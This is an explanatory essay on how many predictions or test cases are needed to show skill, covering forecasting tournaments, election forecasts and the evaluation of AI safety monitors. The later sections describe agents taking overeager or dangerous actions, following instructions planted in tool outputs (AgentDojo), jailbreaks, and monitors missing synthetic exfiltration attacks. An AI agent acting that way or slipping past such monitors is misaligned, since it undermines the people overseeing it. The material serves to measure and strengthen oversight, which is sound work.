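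### Why the winner of a tournament may not be the best forecaster

Forecasting tournaments also select an extreme result, and *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found that the winner can be far from the best forecaster. In its simulation, 300 contestants gave probabilities for the same 100 questions, and the lowest total squared error won. The typical errors in their probabilities ranged evenly from almost zero to 0.3, so the 100th-best contestant was off by about 0.1 on each question. The winner most often ranked around 100th in skill, and the very best contestants never won.

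In a contest between two people, the better forecaster usually wins. In 87% of simulated tournaments, someone who always states the true probability beats someone who is off by 0.1. But in a larger contest, the few best contestants state nearly the same probabilities and so score nearly the same, which gives them effectively one chance to be lucky as a group. The dozens of contestants who are off by about 0.1 differ from each other, and a few of them happen to err toward what actually occurs, which raises their scores.

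In the simplest case, every event has a true probability of 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so about 15 out of 100 such contestants will beat the perfect forecaster.

The paradox depends on the best forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants substantial errors, better forecasters were again more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the top forecasters than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Aldous concludes that picking tournament winners as the best forecasters deserves some scrutiny. The superforecasters' strong second year is better evidence of their skill than the scores that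 got them selected, because it came from new questions.

### Choosing a monitor on a small test set

The developer of a monitor may compare dozens of versions that differ in prompt, alarm threshold or underlying model on the same test cases, then report the best version's score. Suppose twenty versions all have a true miss rate of 17%, and the developer tests each on 52 risky actions. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss about four of the 52 on average, an apparent miss rate of 8%. Real versions of one monitor tend to miss the same cases, so the gap between the apparent and true rates would be smaller, but it would rarely disappear. The developer could measure the gap by testing the chosen version on new cases.

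*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, November 2026) shows both how to guard against this and how hard it is to keep test data untouched. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building software that checks agents' actions against written rules. The study compared 24 models on 2,643 synthetic actions, using rules such as one against permanently deleting data. Each model judged the actions twice, once with only a one-sentence definition of each rule and once with added examples of what did and didn't count.

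Beno split the actions by scenario, so no scenario appeared in both the development set and the holdout, and sealed the holdout before running any model. Adding examples raised recall on the holdout for all 23 models still available. Beno also built a confirmation set of 320 actions from 16 new scenarios. The table gives recall for the six models Beno named before building the confirmation set.

| Model | Definitions only, holdout | Definitions only, new scenarios | With examples, holdout | With examples, new scenarios |
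|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 84.6% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% | 86.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| SubQ Snap | 90.4% | 89.3% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GLiDE | 87.3% | 83.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 87.0% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 50.1% | 80.1% | 69.7% |

With examples, all six models did worse on the new scenarios, and the five strongest missed between 3% and 6% of the risky cases, up from under 2%. Selection can't explain the whole decline, because five of the six also did worse with definitions only, which suggests that the new scenarios were harder. The examples still helped these six models, by between 6 and 20 percentage points.

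The study began with a preregistered run of six models, for which Beno recorded the plan before seeing the results. Beno designed the later comparisons after looking at earlier ones, and reused the holdout for them. The first comparison on the confirmation set changed both the wording of the rules and the position of some shared instructions, so Beno ran a cleaner comparison on the same 16 scenarios, which produced the figures for new scenarios. Beno discloses all of this and calls the follow-up exploratory.

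The reuse weakens the main finding only a little. The language models that wrote the examples had not seen the test cases or any results, and the improvement was large and appeared in 22 of 23 models on the new scenarios. Every model judged the same actions, however, so these are not 22 independent confirmations. The reuse would weaken a claim about which model is best much more. The top seven differed by only half a point of recall on the holdout, while repeating identical requests two weeks later changed the recall of two other models by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Beno sensibly treats the seven as equally accurate and chooses among them mainly on speed, cost and the length of input they accept.

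An outside tester can keep the held-out cases from the developer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this in 2026 when it tested Anthropic's auto mode on synthetic attacks. Apollo shared one set of cases, which Anthropic used to improve the monitor, and then retested the monitor on a second set that Anthropic never saw. On the second set, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

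The combined figure mixes new cases with ones that Anthropic had worked on, so the results for the new cases alone are more informative. If the original miss rate for those was also 12%, then out of every 100 attacks the monitor caught about six that it had previously missed and missed about two that it had previously caught, leaving a miss rate of about 8%. Regression to the mean could account for some of the six, because a monitor whose verdicts vary from run to run will catch some of its earlier misses on a second try. But an unchanged monitor would also miss about as many of its earlier catches, so the imbalance points to a real improvement. Anthropic gives neither the number of cases nor separate miss rates for the two sets, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the imbalance might be luck.

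## How many predictions does it take to show skill?

A record of ten predictions is significantly better than coin flipping, at the 5% level, only if at least nine are right. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 60% scores that well about 5% of the time. At 70% accuracy the chance is 15%, and at 80% it is 38%. Ten predictions will therefore usually fail to show even a large amount of skill. To plan a fairer test, the tester has to decide how much skill is worth detecting and then calculate how many predictions are needed to detect it.

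### The formula

Let *b* be the accuracy of the baseline, *a* the forecaster's true accuracy and *n* the number of independent predictions. Someone with no skill gets a share right that varies around *b* with a standard deviation of √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*). When *n* is fairly large, that share follows a bell curve, and only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center. A one-sided 5% test therefore counts a record as significant if the share right exceeds

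*b* + 1.645 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

The skilled forecaster's share varies around *a* with a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its center, the forecaster has an 80% chance of passing if the cutoff equals

*a* − 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*))) / (*a* − *b*)]²

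| Baseline | True accuracy | Predictions needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 616 |
| 50% | 60% | 153 |
| 50% | 70% | 37 |
| 50% | 80% | 15 |
| 50% | 90% | 8 |
| 80% | 90% | 83 |
| 90% | 95% | 183 |

The number of predictions needed depends mostly on the gap between *a* and *b*. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples that number, as the first two rows show. A forecaster also needs more predictions when the obvious answers are usually right. Someone who is right 90% of the time needs eight predictions to show they do better than a coin flip, but 83 to show they do better than obvious answers that are right 80% of the time.

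The formula is rough for short records because the number of correct predictions must be a whole number. With 15 predictions, significance requires 12 correct, and a forecaster who is right 80% of the time has only a 65% chance of reaching that. The exact binomial calculation gives a requirement of 18 predictions. If the predictions are related, more are needed, because the effective sample size is smaller.

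The Australian television pundits got 13 of 20 predictions right, or 65%. If that was their true accuracy, it would take about 67 predictions to show skill. Metaxas and Leigh found 20 predictions in 32 hours of television, so finding 67 would have taken about 107 hours.

### A century of presidential elections

US presidential elections supply only one new case every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take a skilled forecaster to get more calls right than a pundit who flips a coin. They deliberately made the task easy by assuming that the forecaster's accuracy never changes, that elections are independent of each other, and that the pundit's guesses are unrelated to the forecaster's predictions. Under these assumptions, each one's number of correct calls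 follows a binomial distribution, and the two distributions together give the probability that the forecaster has more. They then looked for the number of elections at which that probability reaches 95%.

The website FiveThirtyEight had called three out of four elections correctly. A forecaster with that 75% accuracy leads after one election with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, trails with probability 12.5%, and is otherwise tied. The probability of leading reaches 95% after 24 elections, or 96 years. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the number of elections from the formula above.

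| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections until 95% likely to lead the pundit | Elections for a 5% test with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 5 |
| 85% | 12 | 11 |
| 75% | 24 | 23 |
| 65% | 65 | 67 |
| 55% | 559 | 616 |

The columns are similar largely by coincidence. A significance test compares the forecaster with a fixed 50%. Grimmer and colleagues compare the forecaster with a pundit, who can have a lucky run, so their comparison is noisier. But they count any lead, even of one election, which is weak evidence of skill because a given coin-flipper leads another 44% of the time after 24 elections. They describe their 95% as a conventional level of significance, but it is closer to power, the chance of detecting real skill. To do significantly better than a fixed 50%, a forecaster would need at least 17 correct calls out of 24, and one who is right 75% of the time has a 77% chance of getting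 them.

They also compared forecasters who state probabilities. In this model the favorite has an 89% chance of winning each presidential election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and an "oracle" always says 89%. The oracle needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. Against someone who always says 85%, it needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years. The oracle beats the 85% forecaster only if the favorite wins more than 87% of the elections, and chance can easily push the share below that even over several centuries.

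Grimmer and colleagues mistakenly report identical results for average absolute error. By that measure, a forecast of 89% beats one of 85% once the favorite has won more than half of the elections, which is already 97% likely after three. Absolute error rewards exaggeration, so someone who always said 100% would beat the oracle in the same way.

State results provide less evidence of skill than their number suggests, because some errors affect many states at once. For example, polls in many states can be wrong because one party's supporters refuse to answer them. If the correlation between any two calls in the same election is 0.2, the effective sample size from that election stays below five, however many states the forecaster calls.

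Grimmer and colleagues measured the effect by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and using it to simulate thousands of years of state-by-state election results, so the model's own forecast was perfect by construction. Using state-level Brier scores, they still needed 21 elections to distinguish that forecast reliably from *The Economist*'s, and 14 to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast.

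### The forecasters reply

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helps with *The Economist*'s forecast, replied to Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He objected mainly that they had reduced each election to a win or a loss when they compared forecasters with coin flips. Forecasters also predict the margin, and nobody predicting the margin would have called the lopsided elections of 1984 or 1996 a toss-up. G. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight likewise wanted them to grade forecasts by their distance from the actual vote share. He also suggested a tougher baseline than a coin flip, which was to predict that each state will vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed using each forecast to trade an imaginary budget on a prediction market, where he expected a coin-flipper to lose heavily.

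Grimmer and colleagues concluded that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years to show more skill than a coin-flipper, and longer to show more skill than a better-informed pundit.

Their own list of past errors supports Gelman on forecasts made just before an election. From 2008 to 2020, FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts missed the two-party vote share by 0.9 percentage points on average. Predicting a tie would have missed by about 2.3 points on average, and by more than FiveThirtyEight did in all four elections. The case is much weaker for forecasts made weeks or months earlier from the state of the economy and the incumbent's standing. The average of these forecasts missed by 2.1 points between 1992 and 2020, and predicting a tie would have missed by 2.3.

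Both sides agree that accuracy alone can't rank the serious forecasts, because the forecasts are too similar and there are too few elections.

### Beating another forecaster

When two people make yes-or-no calls on the same questions, only their disagreements help show who is better. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, and they disagree on 15% of the questions. The better forecaster is then right in two-thirds of the disagreements. By the formula, distinguishing that rate from chance takes about 54 disagreements, or about 360 questions. If they disagreed on 25% of the questions, with the same accuracies, the better forecaster would be right in only 60% of the disagreements, and the test would need about 610 questions.

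The mathematician Niall MacKay works out the equivalent for stated probabilities in *Who has the best probabilities?* If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The penalty for an error of ten percentage points is only 0.01. In Aldous's simplest case, where every event is a toss-up, the score of someone who is ten points off has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a single question and 0.1/√*N* for the average over *N* questions. Luck can therefore easily hide the penalty when *N* is small.

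After 100 questions, the standard deviation is 0.01, the same size as the penalty, so the worse forecaster still beats the perfect one 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the penalty is two standard deviations and the chance is 2%. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead in a one-sided 5% test, the perfect forecaster needs *N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.1/0.01)², or about 620 questions.

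Nikos Bosse of Metaculus ran a simulation that replaced the toss-ups with questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect forecaster stated the true probabilities, while rivals added varying amounts of random error. Bosse scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. Over 50 questions, the noisiest rival beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time. A rival with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster's lead was statistically significant less than half the time.

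Real tournaments have similar limits. In September 2024, partway through a contest between AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professionals, Metaculus had the equivalent of 47 questions after giving related questions less weight. The bot with the highest total against the professionals led them, but the 95% interval for its average lead ran from −14 to 28 points. In the last quarter of 2024, the best bot trailed by 8.9 points on 96 weighted questions, a gap Metaculus reported as not significant (p = 0.079). By the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, with a reported p-value of 0.00001. The intervals were about equally wide in those two quarters, so the lower p-value mostly reflects the larger gap. Metaculus again used about a hundred shared questions in spring 2026, which is enough to detect a gap of 20 points but often not a gap of five.

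AI forecasters have since improved, which makes the comparison harder to settle. In July 2026 ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. Tests of whether four leading submissions were better than the superforecasters gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. Those results are compatible with equal accuracy or with the AI models being somewhat better.

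### What probabilities add

In 2016 some prominent forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 90% chance of winning and others gave her 99%. As yes-or-no calls, these were equally wrong. But the first group gave her loss ten times the probability that the second did (10% versus 1%), so this single election was fairly strong evidence in favor of the first group.

Probabilities also show which predictions a forecaster is sure of. Suppose a forecaster has a 95% chance of being right on each of five questions and a 55% chance on each of five others. If the forecaster gives only yes-or-no answers, a significant record requires at least nine of the ten to be correct, which happens 21% of the time. If the forecaster marks the five confident answers in advance, the tester can decide to count only those. A significant record then requires all five to be correct, which happens 77% of the time.

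Scoring the stated probabilities can also reveal overconfidence. Suppose two forecasters predict a long series of events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one says 70% every time while the other says 90%. Both are predicting "yes" every time, so counting correct predictions could never separate them. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.04, and about 130 questions would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

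How much probabilities help depends on which two forecasters are compared. In simulations by Grimmer and colleagues, it took 21 elections to separate the perfect forecast from *The Economist*'s using state probabilities, and 317 using only state winners. For the prediction market PredictIt, it took 22 elections with probabilities and 23 with winners alone.

### Does past accuracy predict later accuracy?

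Testing one person's skill takes many questions, but researchers can show that skill exists in a group by checking whether the people who do well on some of a tournament's questions also do well on the rest. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, did this with a geopolitical tournament. Its first season had 188 questions, and 326 volunteers made at least five forecasts each. Accuracy on the first 94 questions to be settled correlated with accuracy on the rest at between .36 and .40, depending on how the researchers adjusted for difficulty and timing. The volunteers answered only about 14 questions each on average, but with 326 people, a correlation of that size is more than six standard errors from zero. In the second season, 547 paid participants answered about 55 questions each, and the correlation rose to between .53 and .60.

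Himmelstein and colleagues also found that after 20 questions had been settled, a person's forecasting history predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. But the most useful part of the history then was how many forecasts the person had made. Measured accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions. These counts include all the questions settled in the tournament, and most people had answered only some of them.

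*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects results from several studies. One randomly split each of 515 forecasters' questions into two halves, averaging 21.5 questions each, and found a correlation of .75 between accuracy on the two halves. Correlations between forecasters' ranks in consecutive years were much lower, at .37 and .44. The studies measured accuracy differently, which may explain part of the gap. But random halves also come from the same period, so a forecaster whose view of the world happened to suit that period would do well in both. The year-to-year correlations are therefore the better guide to how someone will do next year.

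The organizers who selected the superforecasters used over 100 questions a season and took the top 2% of thousands of people. Someone judging a single forecaster's record can't rely on such a large group, which is why the required numbers of predictions in the earlier table are so high.

### Do decisions need significance?

People often have to act before 616 predictions are available, and Gelman saw no particular reason for Grimmer and colleagues to demand 95%. For a decision, what matters is the probability of skill and the cost of each kind of mistake. If following a skilled forecaster would gain *G* and following an unskilled one would lose *L*, following is worthwhile on average when

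probability of skill > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose a skilled forecaster's advice would earn $500 and an unskilled one's would lose $100. The threshold is then one in six, or 17%. The table below assumes, as before, that a skilled forecaster is right 80% of the time and an unskilled one 50%.

| Record | p-value | Share of forecasters with skill | Chance that this one has skill | Follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
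| 9 of 12 | 0.073 | 1 in 10 | 33% | Yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.011 | 1 in 100 | 22% | Yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.011 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | No |

The first record isn't significant but is worth acting on, while the last is significant and isn't. The objection is therefore correct about decisions.

People can also act in proportion to the evidence. MacKay describes *Kelly betting*, a rule for choosing what fraction of one's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins with probability *p*, that fraction is 2*p* − 1. A forecaster with a 22% chance of having skill will be right about 56% of the time on average, so the stake is about 13%. If the chance of skill is 2.7%, the stake falls below 2%. MacKay warns that people who overestimate their advantage lose money quickly this way, which is why many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

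When someone has to choose between two forecasters and can switch freely, it makes sense to choose the one with the better record, however small the lead. In the Metaculus simulation, someone doing this would pick the perfect forecaster over the moderately noisy one about 76% of the time. A commenter asked whether a difference too small to find in 100 questions matters at all. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. How much it matters depends on the use, but ten points could easily decide whether a bet is worth making or an insurance policy is worth buying.

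Limited records were also useful in practice. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to forecasters with better records, the error of the crowd's combined forecast fell from 0.271 to between 0.238 and 0.251, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Weights based on the psychological tests instead gave an error of 0.239. Many of the individual records were too short to show skill, but giving one person the wrong weight does little harm to a crowd's combined forecast.

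A well-understood mechanism can justify acting on even fewer cases, because it raises the probability of skill before any record exists. For example, people can trust a prediction that Wyoming will vote Republican without a record of 37 elections. A programmer can read a rule that blocks one exact command and confirm with a few tests that it works, although this doesn't show how much harm the rule prevents. The evidence for the mechanism has to come from outside the record, so an explanation invented to fit nine correct predictions isn't further evidence of skill.

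Grimmer and colleagues accept that theory can rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals", but doubt that it can settle disputes between serious election forecasters, because they all have plausible theories. They also object mainly to public claims of forecasting skill. A gambler can reasonably act on a 22% chance that a forecaster has skill, but that chance is too low for the forecaster to advertise the skill as established.

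When a mistake would be serious, trusting a forecaster takes stronger evidence than ordinary statistical significance. If the loss from trusting an unskilled forecaster would be 100 times the gain from trusting a skilled one, the probability of skill has to exceed 99%. If one forecaster in ten has skill, a record of nine correct predictions out of ten raises that probability to only 75%. A record of 29 out of 36 would be enough, but that takes twice as many predictions as the 18 needed for a significance test with 80% power.

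## How many risky actions must a monitor be tested on?

In March, Anthropic tested the monitor in Claude Code on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 overeager ones. If all 10,000 were harmless and independent, and the monitor blocked 40 of them, the exact 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0.29% to 0.54%. The interval for its recall runs from 70% to 92%. Testing another million harmless actions would narrow the false-alarm interval but not the recall interval, because recall is calculated only from the overeager actions.

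Positives are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* evaluates a swab test that its designers expected to detect 90% of infections and to give a negative result for 95% of uninfected people. They wanted to estimate each rate to within five percentage points. With one participant in ten infected, they needed 1,383 participants to estimate the detection rate and only 82 to estimate the rate of correct negatives. If one in a thousand had been infected, they would have needed about 138,000 and 74.

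### Four targets

The number of risky actions needed depends on what the tester wants to establish. The last column of the table assumes that one action in 1,000 is risky and that people label actions drawn at random.

| Goal | Positives needed | Random actions to label |
|---|---|---|
| Know a recall near 83% to within five points | 217 | 217,000 |
| Show that recall exceeds 80% when it is truly 90% | 83 | 83,000 |
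| Show that the miss rate is below 5%, with no misses | 59 | 59,000 |
| The same, with one miss allowed | 93 | 93,000 |
| Show that the miss rate is below 1%, with no misses | 299 | 299,000 |
| The same, with one miss allowed | 473 | 473,000 |
| Tell 83% recall from 90% on separate samples | 370 for each monitor | 740,000 in total |

**Knowing the recall.** Setting the textbook 95% margin of error for a recall *R* equal to *h* and solving for the number of positives, *n*, gives

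*n* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *h*²

When *R* is 0.83 and *h* is 0.05, *n* is 217. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) generally suggest a 95% interval no more than ten points wide, which is the same margin of five points either side. They divide *n* by the share of positives in the population to get the total sample size, as in the last column of the table. A margin of 2.5 points would take about 870 positives, and a margin of about ten points would take 52.

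**Beating a minimum.** Testing whether a monitor's recall exceeds 80% uses the calculation from the previous section, with 80% as the baseline. With 83 positives, a monitor passes if it catches at least 73, which a monitor with a true recall of 90% would do 79% of the time. With 52 positives, it would have to catch at least 47, which it would do only 58% of the time. The monitor in Claude Code caught 43 of 52, or 83%. If that is its true recall, showing that it exceeds 80% would take about 1,055 positives, because the gap is only three points.

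**Ruling out a high miss rate.** The sample sizes for a test with no misses come from the zero-failure formula. Allowing one miss requires a longer test but gives a good monitor a better chance of passing. A monitor that truly misses 1% of risky actions has a 55% chance of catching all 59 in the shorter test, and a 76% chance of missing at most one of the 93 in the longer test. The tester has to choose between the two plans before starting.

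**Telling two monitors apart.** If each monitor gets its own sample, the errors in both recalls add up. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, each sample needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*R*₁(1 − *R*₁) + *R*₂(1 − *R*₂)] / (*R*₁ − *R*₂)²

positives, which is about 370 for recalls of 83% and 90%. A developer who tests two versions on 52 positives each will usually fail to detect a difference of that size.

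### Finding enough positives

The last column of the table gives averages. A random sample of 217,000 actions could easily contain only 200 risky ones. The tester would have to label about 242,000 actions to be 95% sure of finding at least 217 risky ones.

Measuring precision takes much less labeling than measuring recall, because people only have to label actions that the monitor flagged. If one action in 1,000 were risky, the monitor in Claude Code would have a precision of about 17%, and labeling some 220 flagged actions would be enough to measure that to within five percentage points. Measuring recall also requires finding the risky actions that the monitor missed, which are scattered among hundreds of thousands of unflagged ones.

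Testers can label fewer actions by oversampling those most likely to be risky and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1,000 of them risky. The monitor flags 5,000 actions. A different model then scores the unflagged ones and picks out 10,000 that look suspicious. People label 10,000 actions in total, divided among the flagged actions, the suspicious unflagged ones and the rest.

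| Group | Actions | Truly risky | Labelled | Risky ones in the sample, on average | Actions each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 5,000 | 830 | 1,000 | 166 | 5 |
| Unflagged but suspicious | 10,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 15 | 10 |
| All others | 985,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.16 | 123 |

If the samples contain 166, 15 and 0 risky actions, the tester estimates that the monitor caught 166 × 5 = 830 and missed 15 × 10 = 150. The estimated recall is 830/980, or 85%, close to the true 83%. A purely random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about ten risky ones. If the monitor had caught eight of those, the exact interval for its recall would run from 44% to 97%.

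In a simulation with 60 labels from each of ten score bands, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that this method reduced the variance of estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014. The typical error fell from about 18 percentage points to 12, which is still large.

The correction requires that every action has some chance of being selected, as *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes, and that the tester knows that chance. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions don't meet the second requirement, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be discovered.

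According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a poor scoring model makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but a single one can still be far off. In the example, there is a 15% chance that the 8,000 labels from the last group include a risky action. One such action would count as 123 misses and lower the estimated recall to 75%. More often the tester finds none and slightly overestimates recall. By the rule of three, 8,000 harmless labels are still compatible with about 370 risky actions in that group, which would make recall only about 62%. Using fewer labels therefore depends on trusting the scoring model to have found most of what the monitor missed. The scoring model should differ from the monitor as much as possible, because the monitor's own scores will be low for the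 risky actions it confidently misclassified.

**Synthetic positives** make the search unnecessary. With 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, the exact interval for the monitor's miss rate is only about 4% to 7%. But this applies to real attempts only if the monitor misses them as often as it misses synthetic ones. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks should not be taken as the rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the monitor's weak points. The plan for evaluating the respiratory test also included adding archived and laboratory-made specimens for the rarer infections.

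**Rare-event simulation** is for failures too rare to find by random sampling. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a typical error of 10% takes about ten million random trials. One alternative is *subset simulation*, which engineers developed to study structural failures. It needs a score for how close each trial came to failing. The tester keeps the 10% of trials that came closest, generates new trials similar to those, and repeats. Five rounds, each keeping one trial in ten, reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. At 20,000 trials per round, that takes about 100,000 trials. To apply this to a monitor, the tester would need a score that rises as a risky action gets closer to escaping detection, and a way to generate variations on the highest-scoring actions.

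In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-designed score with one learned from examples of failures and non-failures. They used it to estimate the rate of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a language model to produce forbidden content. Their estimates differed from reference rates by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after they refitted a correction factor using labelled examples of the new attacks. The method therefore still needs some real failures of the kind whose rate it is estimating. Their mathematical guarantee is also of limited use for safety claims, because it doesn't limit how far the estimate could be too low. It ensures only, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is no more than 20 times too high.

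### A test with 38 positives

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows what a small number of positives can and can't establish. Gao tested *activation monitors*, which read the numerical activity inside an agent's language model instead of its words. One test used AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks in which an agent's tools return material containing planted instructions. Gao ran each case ten times. Just after the agent read the planted instruction, the monitors predicted whether the agent would follow it.

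A case counted as positive if the agent carried out the instruction in at least one run, and as negative if at least one run was safe, so a case could count as both. Gao compared a monitor that used only text and other visible information, one that used activations, and a combination of the two. Gao set the alarm thresholds using 100 separate negative cases, aiming to keep false alarms below either 5% or 10%.

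Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases and required a detection rate of at least 80% under both limits. The test produced only 38. Gao labeled the test "support-insufficient", added no cases and promoted no monitor. The brackets contain exact 95% intervals.

| False-alarm limit | Monitor | False alarms, of 75 negative cases | Detections, of 38 positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Visible information | 2 (0.3% to 9.3%) | 2 (0.6% to 17.8%) |
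| 5% | Activations | 0 (0% to 4.8%) | 2 (0.6% to 17.8%) |
| 5% | Combined | 0 (0% to 4.8%) | 1 (0.1% to 13.8%) |
| 10% | Visible information | 15 (11.7% to 30.8%) | 22 (40.8% to 73.7%) |
| 10% | Activations | 14 (10.6% to 29.3%) | 20 (35.8% to 69.0%) |
| 10% | Combined | 15 (11.7% to 30.8%) | 22 (40.8% to 73.7%) |

Two more positives would hardly have changed the results. Every interval for the detection rate is entirely below 80%, and every interval for the false-alarm rate with the 10% limit is entirely above 10%. Gao also says that the main conclusions don't depend on the shortfall.

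The minimum would have mattered much more if a monitor had done well. A monitor that detected 32 of 40 positive cases would have met the 80% requirement, but the exact interval for its recall would have run from 64% to 91%. Forty positive cases are therefore too few to be confident that a good monitor meets the requirement, though they are enough to reject a bad one.

Medical researchers often use a higher minimum. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six risk models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from the records of over two million British patients, to see how stable the measured performance was. They recommended at least 100 events, such as heart attacks or deaths, and ideally 200 or more. As a warning, they cite a study that tested a model on a single event and reported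 a perfect score of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Gao's minimum is less than half that of Collins and colleagues. For a recall near 83%, 40 positives give a margin of error of about 12 points, 100 give about seven and 200 about five. But Collins and colleagues derived their rule for other measures, such as how well a model ranks patients by risk. Even for those, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that 200 events can be too few, especially for checking whether predicted probabilities match how often events happen. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point and recommend calculating the sample size from the precision required. This is easy for recall, and at 83% a margin of five points happens to require close to 200 positives.

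A test can also have too few harmless cases. Suppose a tester sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The chance that more than 5% of new harmless cases will score higher is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% once *m* reaches 59. For a 10% limit, 29 cases are enough. In a separate test of an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, so no threshold qualified under either limit and the monitors never raised an alarm. Gao did not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

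The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one case is a single action or a whole task. If each harmless action has an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, a task with ten of them has a 40% chance of at least one. On the same assumption, Claude Code's rate of 0.4% would give a session with 30 checked actions an 11% chance of an unnecessary block. Because actions from one session tend to resemble each other, Anthropic's 10,000 actions probably provide less information than 10,000 independent ones would.

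### Comparing two monitors on the same actions

Testing two monitors on separate samples is wasteful when both can judge the same actions. As with two forecasters, only the disagreements count, which here are the *b* actions that only one monitor catches and the *c* that only the other does. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. **McNemar's test** checks whether the split is more lopsided than chance would explain. For large samples, it uses

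*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For small samples there is an exact version based on the binomial distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare the two versions using 21 children tested for a breathing problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the problem only afterwards and one only before. The other 13 don't affect the results. The formula gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues show that the exact test's p-values tend to be too large, and recommend a compromise called the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.039 here.

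The less often two monitors disagree, the fewer positives a paired test needs. Suppose one monitor has a recall of 83% and the other 90%. If the better one catches everything the other does, they disagree on 7% of positives, and a paired test needs about 110 positives for 80% power. If their misses are independent, they disagree on 24%, and the test needs about 376, roughly half the total of 740 needed when each monitor is tested on a separate sample.

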